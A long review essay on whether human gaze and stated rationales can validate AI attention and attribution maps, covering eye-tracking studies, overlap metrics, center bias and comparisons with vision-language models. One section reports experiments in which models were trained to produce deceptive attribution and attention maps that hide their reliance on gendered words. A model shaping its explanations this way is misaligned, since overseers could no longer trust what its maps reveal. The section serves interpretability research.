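*The 'Saw but Forgot' error* compares drivers' gaze on objects they did and did not report at road junctions. Drivers failed to report an approaching motorcycle 16 times, and in 11 of those cases they had looked at it. The researchers compared each of the 11 with a trial where the same driver did report a motorcycle, and found no significant difference in the number of looks or the time spent looking. With only 11 pairs, the test could easily have missed a modest difference, but the gaze data still could not have reliably separated the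 two kinds of trial.

### How much gaze reveals about the task

Evidence that gaze reflects a viewer's thinking goes back decades. In 1967 the Russian psychologist Alfred Yarbus published the eye movements of one person who had viewed Ilya Repin's painting *Unexpected Visitor* under seven different instructions, which included estimating the family's wealth and remembering what the people wore. The traces looked strikingly different, and many people concluded that researchers could infer from a trace what the viewer was thinking about.

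In 2012, Greene and colleagues tested whether eye movements reveal what task a person is doing. Observers looked at photographs for ten seconds each while doing one of four tasks, such as memorizing the picture or judging which decade it came from. The researchers gave a classifier summary statistics of the eye movements, including the number of fixations and their average length. The classifier could identify the photograph and the person better than chance, but not the task, which it got right 25.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Human judges who saw the eye-movement traces also failed to identify the task.

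This failure was partly due to the statistics. Borji and Itti (2014), in *Defending Yarbus*, reanalyzed Greene's data with a different classifier and got 34.12% right. They also repeated Yarbus's experiment with 21 people, 15 scenes and his seven questions, and reached 24.21%, where guessing would give 14.29%. Both results are well above chance, but the classifiers were still wrong most of the time. Haji-Abolhassani and Clark reached 59.64% on Greene's data, according to a table in Cole, Kuntzelman and colleagues (2021), *Convolutional neural networks can decode eye movement data*. They used hidden Markov models, which treat viewing as a series of jumps from one region to another.

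The order of looking seems to matter, then, and gaze maps leave it out. More direct evidence comes from Cole and colleagues, who had students search scenes, memorize them or rate how pleasant they were, and trained neural networks to tell which task each student was doing. The networks consistently did better with timelines of eye positions and pupil size than with the same data plotted as pictures. Some information about the task remains without the order, though. In *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling*, Fačevicová, Vymazal and Popelka (2026) repeated the Yarbus experiment with 144 people and could infer the task at better than chance using only how people divided their viewing time among seven areas of the painting.

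Gaze also carries information about what people expect and choose. In the 30-driver study, drivers on correct trials began looking at the place where the hazard would appear about two seconds before it did. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *When do real road hazards become predictable?*, asked 24 drivers to predict where hazards would be, and the predictions correlated at 0.52 with where 30 other drivers had looked. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Through Their Eyes*, analyzed 575 sessions in which people chose a movie from a grid of 15 posters. In more than 90% of sessions, the person clicked one of the two posters they had looked at longest. The link is strong, though people may have spent some of that time looking at a poster just to move the cursor to it.

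So gaze carries information about what a person is doing, but inferring their decision process from it is harder. The classifiers in the Yarbus debate choose among a handful of tasks that the experimenter has already listed. Two radiologists, one following the AND rule and the other the OR rule, have the same task, and nothing in these experiments suggests that a classifier could tell them apart. Cole and colleagues themselves note that even different tasks can involve processes that produce indistinguishable eye movements.

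### Looking to decide and looking to explain

If gaze depends on the task, so does the human map that researchers compare with a model's. An attribution map is supposed to explain a classification, so it is unclear whether researchers should compare it with the gaze of people classifying an image or of people explaining their answer.

Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation strategies in humans versus current explainable artificial intelligence*, recorded both the gaze and the explanations of 62 participants. The participants classified 160 images in 20 categories, such as horses, harps and pizzas, and explained how they had done it. Their gaze was more exploratory while they were explaining. A sensible reason, which Qi and colleagues gave in advance as a hypothesis, is that someone classifying an image can stop as soon as she has enough to go on, while someone explaining it may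 try to cover everything relevant.

In the pneumothorax example, a radiologist who follows the OR rule might look only at the white line before she decides. When she explains the decision to a student, she may well point out the area without lung markings too. A model that uses both cues would match the gaze map from her explanation better, although the map from before her decision is closer to how she decided.

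Qi and colleagues also compared the human maps with attribution maps for ResNet50, a standard image network. The attribution maps were most similar to the gaze of people who explored widely. Maps from masking methods such as RISE were closer to human strategies than Grad-CAM maps were. Because the network was the same throughout, this difference reflects the choice of attribution method rather than a difference in how the network decides. A single overlap score therefore depends on the researcher's choice of both human task and attribution method.

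### The reasons people give

Rationales are people's own accounts of what they used, and the classic argument against relying on such accounts is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). It reviews experiments in which psychologists had changed people's behavior and then asked them about it.

In one experiment, people took a series of painful electric shocks during a learning task and then agreed to do it again. Some were given a good reason for the second round and others a poor one. In theory, people with a poor reason would persuade themselves that the shocks weren't so bad. Those with a poor reason did learn faster, and their skin showed a weaker stress response, but they didn't report significantly less pain than the others. In another experiment, people wrote an essay against their own opinion and shifted towards the view in the essay. When asked what they had thought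 a week earlier, they gave their new opinion and seemed unaware that it had changed.

In the best-known example, from *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, shoppers judged four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by four to one, but none mentioned its position when asked to explain their choice.

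Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people often explain their own judgments by reporting what they think would plausibly cause such a judgment, rather than by remembering how they made it. These explanations are right only when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible.

This is a bigger problem for expert rationales than it may appear. A radiologist knows very well from her training which signs should lead to a diagnosis of pneumothorax. If asked why she made the diagnosis, she will probably mention the white line, whether she relied on it or on a vague impression that the lung looked wrong. Her rationale would then show what a good reason for the diagnosis is, which is useful for training a model, but it wouldn't be a record of how she made the diagnosis.

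*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who take the stockings case as proof that introspection is untrustworthy misidentify what introspection is supposed to be about. The argument has some merit, because the effect of position shows up across many shoppers, and a particular shopper may have had nothing to introspect except that one pair felt nicer. But a person can still give a sincere and sensible reason that leaves out the factor that decided the choice, and that is enough to create a problem for overlap studies. Explanations that language models give of their own answers raise the same worry.

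People do not reliably report where they looked. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment by Võ and colleagues in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then sometimes had to click on 12 places they thought they had looked at. They did better than chance, but no better than when they guessed where somebody else might have looked. Researchers who ask people to mark the important regions afterward may therefore be collecting shared beliefs about what is worth looking at. High agreement among annotators wouldn't rule this out, because shared beliefs would also produce agreement.

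### Scrambling the model to test the map

Researchers can test an attribution map by damaging the model and checking whether the map changes, which they can't do with people. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They worried that many maps looked convincing only because they traced the outlines of objects, which a simple edge detector can do without any connection to a model.

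In their first test, they took trained image networks and replaced the learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layer that gives the answer and working back towards the input, and redrew the map after each step. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that still looked the same couldn't have been showing what the network had learned.

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images, so that a picture of a handwritten 3 might be labeled 7, and trained a network until it had memorized the shuffled labels. This network has learned nothing general about what a 3 looks like, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

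Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient method that ignores negative signals on the way back to the image, failed. Its maps are crisp and attractive, but they hardly changed when the upper layers of the network were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed. Methods that multiply a gradient by the image itself, including Integrated Gradients, gave more ambiguous results, because the object's shape remains visible even when the gradient is meaningless.

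It is reassuring that Grad-CAM passes, because so many comparisons with gaze use it, but a map can depend on the network's weights and still be wrong about what the network uses. Binder and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that uninformative, noise-like maps can score very well on the weight test because they change completely each time the weights are randomized. They also found that the test can penalize accurate methods. Parts of the network that respond strongly to an image tend to keep influencing the output after the layers above them are randomized, so an accurate map shouldn't change completely. The test can detect a method that ignores the model, as guided backpropagation largely does, but it is a poor way to rank the methods that pass.

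### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights are part of the network's own computation, so they need a different kind of test, which asks whether a large weight on a word means that the word mattered. Jain and Wallace doubted that it does, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to them. Both papers concern an older type of language model, which reads a text word by word and then uses one set of attention weights to combine what it has read.

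Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the network fixed and searched, for each text, for the attention weights that differed most from the learned ones while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the learned weights fell mainly on the word "waste", but very different weights that favored words like "myself" and "was" gave practically the same prediction. Anyone who had seen only the learned weights would have concluded that the model classified the review as negative because of "waste", even though the prediction did not require those weights.

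Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that finding substitute attention weights for one text at a time doesn't show that any trained network would produce them, because a network calculates its attention weights with parameters it learned together with all the others. So they trained complete networks to make the same predictions as the original with attention weights as different as possible. How well this worked depended on the dataset.

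They also tried giving every word the same weight. The model did about as well on some of Jain and Wallace's datasets, so little could be learned about attention from those datasets. Finally, they passed the learned weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. The learned weights helped this network much more than the weights from the deliberately different models did.

So the learned weights do contain information about which words are useful for the task. People would highlight those words too, though, so the weights can look human even in a model that would give the same answers without those weights.

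Models have changed since then. A modern language model has hundreds of sets of attention weights spread over many layers, and by the later layers each position holds a mixture of information from other positions. A large weight on one position therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is using the word that was originally there. The 2026 experiment by Pinier and colleagues, in which removing the human-like attention heads did less damage than removing random ones, is more relevant to current systems than either side of the original dispute.

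### Changing the map and keeping the answers

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, found that a model's attribution maps can be changed a lot with little loss of accuracy. If the maps showed how the model decides, it should be difficult to change them this much without changing the decisions. They took networks that could already classify photographs and trained them a little more, with an extra penalty that depended on the attribution map. One version of the penalty pushed the highlights out to the border of the picture, and accuracy fell by only around two percentage points. Another version swapped the network's maps for "elephant" and "fire engine". The manipulation worked on attribution methods including Grad-CAM.

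*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi et al., 2020) shows that attention weights can hide what a model depends on. In one task, a model predicted a person's occupation from a short biography, using data in which gender helped to predict the answer. Pruthi and colleagues penalized the model for putting attention on gendered words such as "she". The weights on those words fell to almost nothing and accuracy barely dropped, but the model still depended on the words. People who saw the altered weights were less likely to suspect that the model used gender.

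The models got around the penalty in two ways. A word's influence depends on its attention weight multiplied by the size of the numbers that represent it, so some models made up for the small weights on gendered words by making those numbers larger. In models that read word by word, information about gender spread into the representations of neighboring words, and attention to those words wasn't penalized.

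These researchers set out to produce misleading maps, which ordinary training doesn't reward, so their experiments don't show that ordinary models' maps are misleading. The experiments are more relevant when a model is trained to produce a certain kind of map, as in gaze supervision, which rewards a model for matching human gaze maps as well as for correct answers. Heo and colleagues used a similar procedure, with the picture's border as the target instead of a radiologist's gaze. A model trained to match a radiologist's gaze might come to rely on what the radiologist looks at, or it might only learn to produce the right map, and the map can't show which happened.

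### Current attribution methods

Most of these experiments are five or more years old, and researchers have since designed methods for transformers, the type of network behind current language and vision-language models. Huang and colleagues used three of these methods to produce a model's counterpart to the time people spent looking at each movie poster. Attention Rollout combines only the attention weights of successive layers, so it has the same problems they do. GLIMPSE adds gradients, which make the map specific to the answer the model gave.

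AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, goes furthest from raw attention. It passes the score for the model's answer backwards through the network, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it according to how much each contributed. Attention layers make this difficult because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, the attention weights and the content they act on. AttnLRP has a rule for splitting the credit between them. In tests that remove the highlighted parts of the input and check how the output changes, it did better than earlier methods on several language and image models.

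*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier LRP methods ignored positional encoding, the signal that tells a transformer where each word or image patch is. Some of the credit for an answer belongs to that signal, and the existing rules left it out. This omission matters for comparisons with gaze, which are entirely about where things are. The paper adds rules for position and reports better results on both images and text.

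Methods have improved on these tests, but the older limits remain. AttnLRP still gives each part of the input a single number, so it can't distinguish the AND rule from the OR rule when both cues are present. Shanklin and colleagues showed in 2026 that the tests can also give conflicting results about which of two maps is more faithful. In *Probing human visual strategies using interpretability methods for artificial neural networks*, Alghetaa, Kornblith and Kar (2024) say that inconsistencies among attribution methods make it harder to use them to interpret how networks decide. They therefore check the maps by masking an image according to each map and observing what a network does with what is left.

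Huang and colleagues trained small additions to a model's prompt to make its attention resemble a particular user's gaze. With all three attribution methods they used, the maps matched the user's gaze better and the model predicted the user's clicks better. The closer match to gaze is weak evidence because the training rewarded that match. The improvement in predicted clicks is more interesting, but the training rewarded correct clicks too, so the two could have improved together without either causing the other. Testing whether the model's attention affects its predictions would require changing what it attends to and checking whether its predicted clicks change.

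*A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection* distinguishes attribution and attention maps, which show where a medical model attends, from methods that examine what determines its decision. A counterfactual explanation, for example, identifies the smallest change to an image that would reverse the model's answer. For the pneumothorax model, that change might be erasing the chest drain or filling in lung markings beyond the white line.

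## Overlap between gaze and model maps in image-viewing experiments

Few studies that compare models with people make changes like these. Most measure how similar two heatmaps are, and the similarity can be high for reasons that have little to do with how the person or the model reaches an answer.

### An early comparison

In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (2016), Das, Agrawal and colleagues asked whether networks that answer questions about photographs attend to the same regions as people. They showed online workers a blurred photograph, a question about it and the correct answer. The workers dragged a mouse to sharpen just enough of the photograph for someone else to answer the question. The sharpened regions were used as the human attention map.

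Das and colleagues collected their maps from workers who already knew the answers, not from eye tracking, so the maps are closer to rationales than to gaze. To check that the maps contained enough information to answer the questions, the researchers showed a second group only the partly sharpened images. That group got 78.7% of the answers right, compared with 80.0% for people who saw the original photographs.

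The researchers then took the attention weights of two networks, shrank all the maps to a 14 by 14 grid and compared how the cells ranked in each map. The correlations between networks and people averaged about 0.25, where 0 is chance, compared with 0.62 between two people. The networks also matched people less well than a saliency model, which predicts where people will look in a picture without being given the question and reached 0.50. The more accurate of the two networks matched people slightly better, though later work on image classifiers found that overlap fell as accuracy rose.

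Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, point out that low similarity between human and model maps has at least three possible explanations. The network may use unsuitable parts of the image, the attribution method may misrepresent what the network uses, or people may be wrong about which parts matter. The similarity score can't distinguish between these explanations, so Müller and colleagues hid most of each image and had both people and a standard image network classify what was left. When attribution maps determined which parts stayed visible, largely the same methods produced fragments that were easy for people and for the network to classify, but human and network performance diverged when people's gaze or drawings determined the visible parts. The parts of an image that are enough for a person to classify it may therefore not be enough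 for a network, even if both can classify the full image.

In a 2023 experiment by Liu's group, human eye movements picked out the regions a network depended on better than four attribution methods did. A low overlap score in that case would have been caused by errors in the attribution method.

### Four ways to score two maps

Suppose both maps cover the same grid, and each adds up to 1. The human map has the value *h<sub>i</sub>* in cell *i* and the model's map has *m<sub>i</sub>*. The Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line relates the two sets of values:

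r = Σ(h<sub>i</sub> − h̄)(m<sub>i</sub> − m̄) / √[Σ(h<sub>i</sub> − h̄)² Σ(m<sub>i</sub> − m̄)²]

Here h̄ and m̄ are the average values of the two maps. A correlation of 1 means that multiplying every value in one map by the same positive number and adding a constant gives the other map.

Das and colleagues used rank correlation, which applies the same formula after replacing every value with its rank, so only the order of the cells counts. They chose it because a simple setting can make a network's attention more peaked or more even without changing that order.

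Normalized scanpath saliency (NSS) uses the points where people looked instead of a smoothed human map. The researcher rescales the model's map to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at those points. An NSS of 1 means that the map's values where people looked were, on average, one standard deviation above the map's mean.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence treats both maps as probability distributions:

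KL = Σ h<sub>i</sub> ln(h<sub>i</sub> / m<sub>i</sub>)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 when the gaze map and the model's map are identical, and lower values mean a closer match. It rises steeply if people looked somewhere where the model's map is close to zero.

These measures can give very different results. For example, suppose a picture has only four patches and the human map is (0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05). Model A's map is (0.2503, 0.2501, 0.2499, 0.2497), and model B's is (0.30, 0.60, 0.06, 0.04).

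| Measure | Model A (nearly uniform) | Model B (peaked) | Closer to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 1.0 | 0.8 | A |
| Pearson correlation | 0.94 | 0.45 | A |
| NSS | 0.80 | 0.39 | A |
| KL divergence (lower is better) | 0.35 | 0.26 | B |

Model A barely distinguishes between the patches. If its values were attention weights, the network would in effect be averaging the whole picture. But the tiny differences are in the right order, and both correlations ignore their overall size. A map of (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10) would get exactly the same Pearson correlation as A, even though its differences between patches are 500 times as large. Model B concentrates about as much as people do but peaks on the wrong patch. It would be odd to call either model simply "more human".

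Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017), in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, showed that some disagreement between measures is unavoidable, because no single map scores best on all of them even when the true distribution of fixations is known. They simulated fixations from a distribution they made up. That distribution is the best map for NSS, but a blurred version of it is best for KL divergence, and approximately best for Pearson correlation, because researchers blur the human fixations before comparing.

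Kümmerer and colleagues had each model predict the probability of a look at each point, then derived a separate map from that prediction for each measure. The six models they tested then ranked in the same order on every measure. This works for models meant to forecast gaze, but it is unclear how to apply it to an attribution map, which isn't a forecast of gaze. They also noticed that different models' maps for the same measure looked more alike than one model's maps for different measures, which is a good reason to distrust heatmaps printed side by side.

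The best model also depended on the measure when Wang and Vallejo compared how well several commercial vision-language models predicted human gaze. Gemini Pro did best on three of the four measures, including Pearson correlation and NSS, while GPT-4o did best on KL divergence.

### Center bias

People tend to look near the middle of a picture, whatever it shows. According to *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026), this is mainly because photographers tend to put the interesting things in the middle and viewers tend to start there. A model's map that is bright in the middle will therefore overlap with human gaze even if the model has learned nothing about what is in the picture.

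In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016), Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues found that the effect is large. They used 300 photographs that 39 people had each viewed for two seconds, and compared the fixations with several simple maps. One map showed where a single other viewer had looked, and another was a central blob that was the same for every photograph.

One measure of overlap is AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a map gives a higher value to a point where somebody looked than to a random point in the same picture. Guessing scores 0.5. Shuffled AUC replaces the random points with points where people looked in other pictures. Those points are mostly central too, so a map that only highlights the center scores about 0.5.

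| Map | Pearson | NSS | KL (lower is better) | AUC | Shuffled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One other viewer | 0.53 | 1.65 | 6.19 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Central blob | 0.38 | 0.92 | 1.24 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Chance | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.09 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On ordinary AUC, the blob scores almost as well as a real person's gaze map. On KL divergence it scores far better, because one person's map is close to zero in many places where other people looked. The blob scores near chance only on shuffled AUC.

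People tend to look at the center of a picture, and Bylinskii and colleagues note that shuffled AUC penalizes any map that includes this tendency. A map with a low shuffled score can therefore still predict gaze well. But correcting for this tendency is essential when testing whether a model responds to what is in the picture.

Wang and Vallejo asked GPT-4o for a forecast with a mild center bias, and none of their four measures corrects for that bias. GPT-4o's maps scored 0.81 on ordinary AUC. This isn't directly comparable with the blob's 0.78 because the photographs are different, but a good part of the score could come from the center bias.

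Das and colleagues corrected for center bias by discarding every human map that correlated positively with a central map. On the remaining maps, the question-answering networks' correlations with people fell to between 0.04 and 0.11, and the saliency model's fell to −0.06. They concluded that, with center bias discounted, the networks matched people better than the saliency model did. But all of these correlations are small, and discarding human maps that resemble the central map almost guarantees that a saliency model that favors the center will do badly.

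### Four captioning models at Princeton

The most informative recent comparison is by Christian and colleagues at Princeton, because they built the models themselves and varied one part at a time. A captioning model has an encoder, which turns the picture into a grid of patches (here 14 by 14, or 196), and a decoder, which writes the caption one word at a time and reweights the patches for each word.

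They used two encoders. One was a convolutional network (CNN), which builds up its description of the picture from small neighborhoods, and the other was a vision transformer (ViT), which lets distant patches exchange information from the start. They combined each with two decoders: an LSTM, an older design that carries a running summary from word to word, and a transformer. All four models learned from the same roughly 414,000 captions, without any gaze data.

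The researchers tracked the eyes of 49 students who viewed 200 photographs, each with at least one person in it. In the "describe" task, 22 students described the scene. In the "social" task, the other 27 picked a person in the photograph and said what that person was paying attention to. Before the models did the social task, they got extra training on 3,299 captions that said what a person was paying attention to.

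The LSTM models matched human gaze best, reaching 81–89% of the human ceiling, while the transformer models reached 47–74%. The choice of decoder explained nearly five times as much of the variation in overlap as the choice of encoder.

The 89% figure means that the best model predicted a viewer's gaze almost as well as one other viewer's gaze would. The word "ceiling" is misleading, because a map could score higher. Two viewers correlated at only 0.272 on average in the social task, so a single viewer is a noisy standard. Suppose each person's map is a shared pattern plus independent personal variation. If two people correlate at *r*, the shared pattern correlates with each of them at √*r*, which is about 0.52 for the social task. A map that captured the shared pattern perfectly would then score nearly twice the ceiling, well above the best model.

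Some very simple maps matched gaze just as well. The center map in the table below is the students' average gaze on the other 199 photographs, and the person mask is the filled-in outline of every person in the picture. The last two columns show the overlap that remains after controlling for the center map, as a share of a ceiling that also controls for it.

| Map | Social | Describe | Social, center removed | Describe, center removed |
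|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN + LSTM | 89% | 89% | 68% | 54% |
| ViT + LSTM | 81% | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| CNN + transformer | 74% | 60% | 54% | 48% |
| ViT + transformer | 57% | 47% | 52% | 36% |
| Center map | 74% | 94% | −2% | −3% |
| Person mask | 98% | 80% | 92% | 72% |

In the describe task, the center map, which doesn't use the picture, overlapped with people's gaze better than all four models did. In the social task, the person mask did better than all four, even after the correction. Neither the map nor the mask has a decision process. The mask can't describe a scene or work out what anyone is paying attention to, yet it overlaps with people's gaze almost as well as another person's gaze does.

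The correction also changes the order of the models. In the describe task, the ViT with an LSTM moves ahead of the CNN with an LSTM, and with a CNN encoder, the LSTM's advantage over the transformer is no longer statistically significant. All four models still match people better than chance, so they carry some information about the particular picture. Molmo, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, had raw scores similar to those of the best captioning model but did clearly better with the center removed, at 78% and 89%.

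Christian and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely attention spread across the 196 patches in each map. If *H* is a map's entropy divided by the largest possible value, 196<sup>H</sup> gives the effective number of patches it covers. People's gaze covered about 18 patches in the social task and 26 in the describe task. The LSTM models covered about 195, and the transformer models covered roughly 91 to 148.

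The models with the highest overlap were therefore close to model A in the four-patch example. Their weights were almost equal everywhere, but the small differences ranked parts of the picture in roughly the same order as people did, which raises the rank correlation. Each map averages the weights over all the words in a caption, so the weights for a single word may have been more concentrated. If they weren't, the LSTM received something close to the plain average of the picture. Setting all the weights equal, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did with language models, would show whether the small differences affected the captions.

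Christian and colleagues suggest that diffuse maps may have an advantage. People have to explore a new picture before they know what to say about it, whereas the model receives all 196 patches at once, and a map that covers most of the picture can account for some of that exploration. Blurring gives this suggestion some support because it raised every model's overlap by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points of the ceiling. It did not change the ranking of the four models, which was also similar on five other measures, including shuffled AUC.

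The LSTM models have a single set of attention weights, but each transformer model has 32 heads, and the researchers reported the most human-like one. They chose it on four-fifths of the photographs and scored it on the rest. The same head ranked first every time, so the result isn't due to chance in picking the best of 32.

But because the head was chosen for its match, the number measures only how human-like the most human-like head is, and the other 31 heads also contribute to the caption. Molmo's head was chosen from 784. Pinier and colleagues' head-removal result is a reason not to assume that the best-matching head matters most. The selection does make the comparison between decoders more convincing, because the transformers scored lower even with the best of 32 heads selected.

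People's average maps for the two tasks correlated at 0.658. The LSTM models' maps changed less between tasks (correlations of 0.745 and 0.767), and the transformers' maps changed much more (0.344 and 0.349). The LSTM models were therefore numerically closer to people, although Christian and colleagues describe the transformers as more like people in this respect.

The figures also measure only how much a map changed, so a model could match people on them even if its attention shifted in the wrong direction. The students changed their gaze because of an instruction, whereas the models' maps changed after further training on a different kind of caption.

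The team also tested whether the attention maps could predict brain scans from eight people who had viewed about 1,000 photographs. They fitted a regression from the 196 weights to activity at each point on the brain's surface, then compared the result with one from shuffled photographs. Every model predicted activity better than the shuffled version in each of four broad brain regions.

The researchers had expected the best predictions in the parietal cortex, which helps set spatial priorities, but predictions there were the worst of the four regions. One possible reason is that the people in the scanner kept their eyes on the center and judged whether they had seen each photograph before, which is quite different from captioning it.

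The encoder affected how well a model predicted brain activity, but the decoder had no significant effect overall. With the CNN encoder, the transformer decoder predicted brain activity better than the LSTM did, the reverse of the gaze result. So which of these two models is "more human" depends on whether the human data come from an eye tracker or a brain scanner. Edge strength in each patch, a simple measure of the image, predicted activity in the early visual cortex better than any of the four captioning models did, though the models did better in later regions.

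Christian and colleagues caution that their LSTM and transformer decoders also differ in size and depth, so the gap in overlap may not be due to the type of decoder.

### When the viewer's goal changes

A center map and a person mask stay the same whatever the viewer wants to know, so they can match people's gaze well on one task but can't reproduce how it shifts when the task changes. Changing the viewer's goal is therefore a much better test than measuring overlap on a single task, provided that researchers check where attention moved as well as how far.

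In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang (2026) compared two models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, with human gaze on 4,887 scenes. Ten people searched each scene for an object such as a bottle, and another ten viewed the same scenes to prepare for a memory test. Zhang gave the models matching instructions and asked them to name the points they would look at. According to Zhang, such models typically aren't trained on human gaze.

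When the object was in the scene, both people and models mostly went straight to it. Qwen's search maps then correlated with human search maps at 0.73, which may only show that it can find a stop sign. The scenes without the object are more interesting, because the model has to infer where it would probably be. These are Qwen's average correlations with people on those scenes:

| Instruction to Qwen | People searching | People memorizing |
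|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Memorize | 0.35 | 0.48 |

Each instruction produced maps that matched the gaze of people with the same goal better than the gaze of people with the other goal. The size of this crossover was (0.45 − 0.19) − (0.35 − 0.48) = 0.39 for Qwen and 0.33 for Gemma. If a model had produced the same map under both instructions, the two differences would be equal and the crossover would be 0, however high the correlations were.

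DeepGaze II, a saliency model trained on human gaze, matched people's gaze about as closely as Qwen did on the memorizing task, with a correlation of 0.46. Its correlation was only 0.30 when the task was to search for an absent object. A study that used only the memorizing task would have missed this difference between the two models.

Zhang also checked the direction of the change, which the Princeton comparison between tasks left open. For each scene, he subtracted the memory map from the search map, once for people and once for the model, and correlated the two differences. In scenes without the object, the correlation averaged 0.31 for Qwen and 0.25 for Gemma, and was positive in 92% and 87% of scenes, respectively. The models' attention usually shifted in roughly the same direction as people's.

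This is good evidence that the models use the goal together with knowledge of where things are usually found. Center bias may explain a small part of the agreement, since both models favored the center when memorizing but not when searching, and people also looked somewhat further from the center when searching. But a general move outward wouldn't explain all of it, because it doesn't determine which part of the edge to look at.

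There is weaker evidence that the models attend to those places when they process a picture. The maps consist of points that the models named in answer to a prompt, so Zhang also made maps from the models' attention weights. With these maps, the crossover on scenes without the object shrank to 0.19 for Qwen and 0.26 for Gemma.

Zhang chose the layers for these maps in a pilot test on 54 other images, partly by how well their maps matched human gaze. He used different layers for the two goals, so some of the crossover may come from the choice of layers rather than from the goal.

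Zhang warns that similar behavior doesn't mean that models and people share a mechanism, and his own data support this. People search a scene to find out whether the bottle is there, but Qwen's written reasoning often concluded that there was no bottle and then listed places where one might have been. The prompt encouraged this order by asking for likely locations only if the object wasn't clearly visible. Written reasoning is also not always an accurate record of what a model does, but if it is roughly accurate here, Qwen produced a human-like search map after it had finished searching.

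The order of the points fits this explanation. On the search task, the order in which the models named locations matched the order of human fixations hardly better than a random shuffle of the same points did. The match was slightly closer on the memory task.

### Shared errors in HumanVQA

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models mainly by their mistakes. The researchers collected answers from 153 people and 20 models to the same questions about 960 images. People saw each image either for 80 milliseconds, generally too short to move the eyes, or for as long as they liked, and they read the question either before or after seeing the image.

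Six of the models were dual encoders, which process the image and the text separately and then compare the results. Their mistakes overlapped most with those of people who had only glimpsed the image, but the overlap was about what their low accuracy would predict. The other 14 pass the image and the question to a language model together. On average, their mistakes overlapped more with those of people who had taken their time, and for most of these models the overlap was greater than their accuracy would predict.

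Kang and colleagues describe their findings as "similarities in which items are missed, not evidence of shared mechanisms", and they do not conclude that dual encoders see like people at a glance and the other models see like people who search. The agreement was also modest. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best pairings of a model with a viewing condition reached about 0.4, while one person agreed with the majority of the others at 0.63 when people read the question first and took their time.

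Their gaze comparison is even more limited. They made masking-based attribution maps for two models of each type and recorded people's gaze with webcams. The dual encoders' maps were diffuse, like the gaze of people who hadn't yet read the question, and the other two models' maps were more concentrated, like the gaze of people who had. But the researchers measured only how much of the image each map covered, so a model's map could match human gaze perfectly on this measure while highlighting a different part of the image.

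The contrast also faded when Kang and colleagues added models. Among eleven models, two versions of Qwen had the most concentrated maps, and the ranking of the other nine did not follow model type. The researchers call the gaze comparison preliminary.

They also asked twelve of the models to predict what a person would answer under a given viewing condition, such as after an 80-millisecond glimpse. The instruction changed 9% to 60% of the answers, depending on the model, but it didn't bring the pattern of mistakes any closer to that of people in that condition. Zhang's models, a different set, did shift the points they named much as people shift their gaze when the goal changes, so a human-like map may be easier to produce on request than human-like mistakes.

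## Drivers' gaze compared with driving and detection models

On the road, the part of the scene that matters can change within a second, which a photograph doesn't capture. Zhang suggests that vision-language models have learned enough about where things are usually found that they could help automated cars prioritize places where a hazard may appear. He adds that this would first need testing on moving scenes.

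### Predicting accidents from two-second clips

Ryu and Wallraven compared people and models on moving scenes. They took 100 driving videos, half of which led to a collision. They discarded the last half second before the collision, or before the end of a safe video, because the answer would be too obvious by then. They cut the preceding six seconds into five two-second clips, each starting one second after the previous one.

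Thirty licensed drivers watched all 500 clips in random order while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. After each clip they pressed a key to say whether an accident was about to happen. Five vision-language models did the same task with six differently worded prompts.

The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of "accident" answers that are right) and recall *R* (the share of real accidents that get that answer):

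F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The score is the average of the F1 for "accident" and the F1 for "no accident". Tossing a coin would score about 0.5, and always answering "no accident" would score 0.33.

| Seconds before the event | 6.5–4.5 | 5.5–3.5 | 4.5–2.5 | 3.5–1.5 | 2.5–0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
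| o4-mini | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| InternVL-3 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

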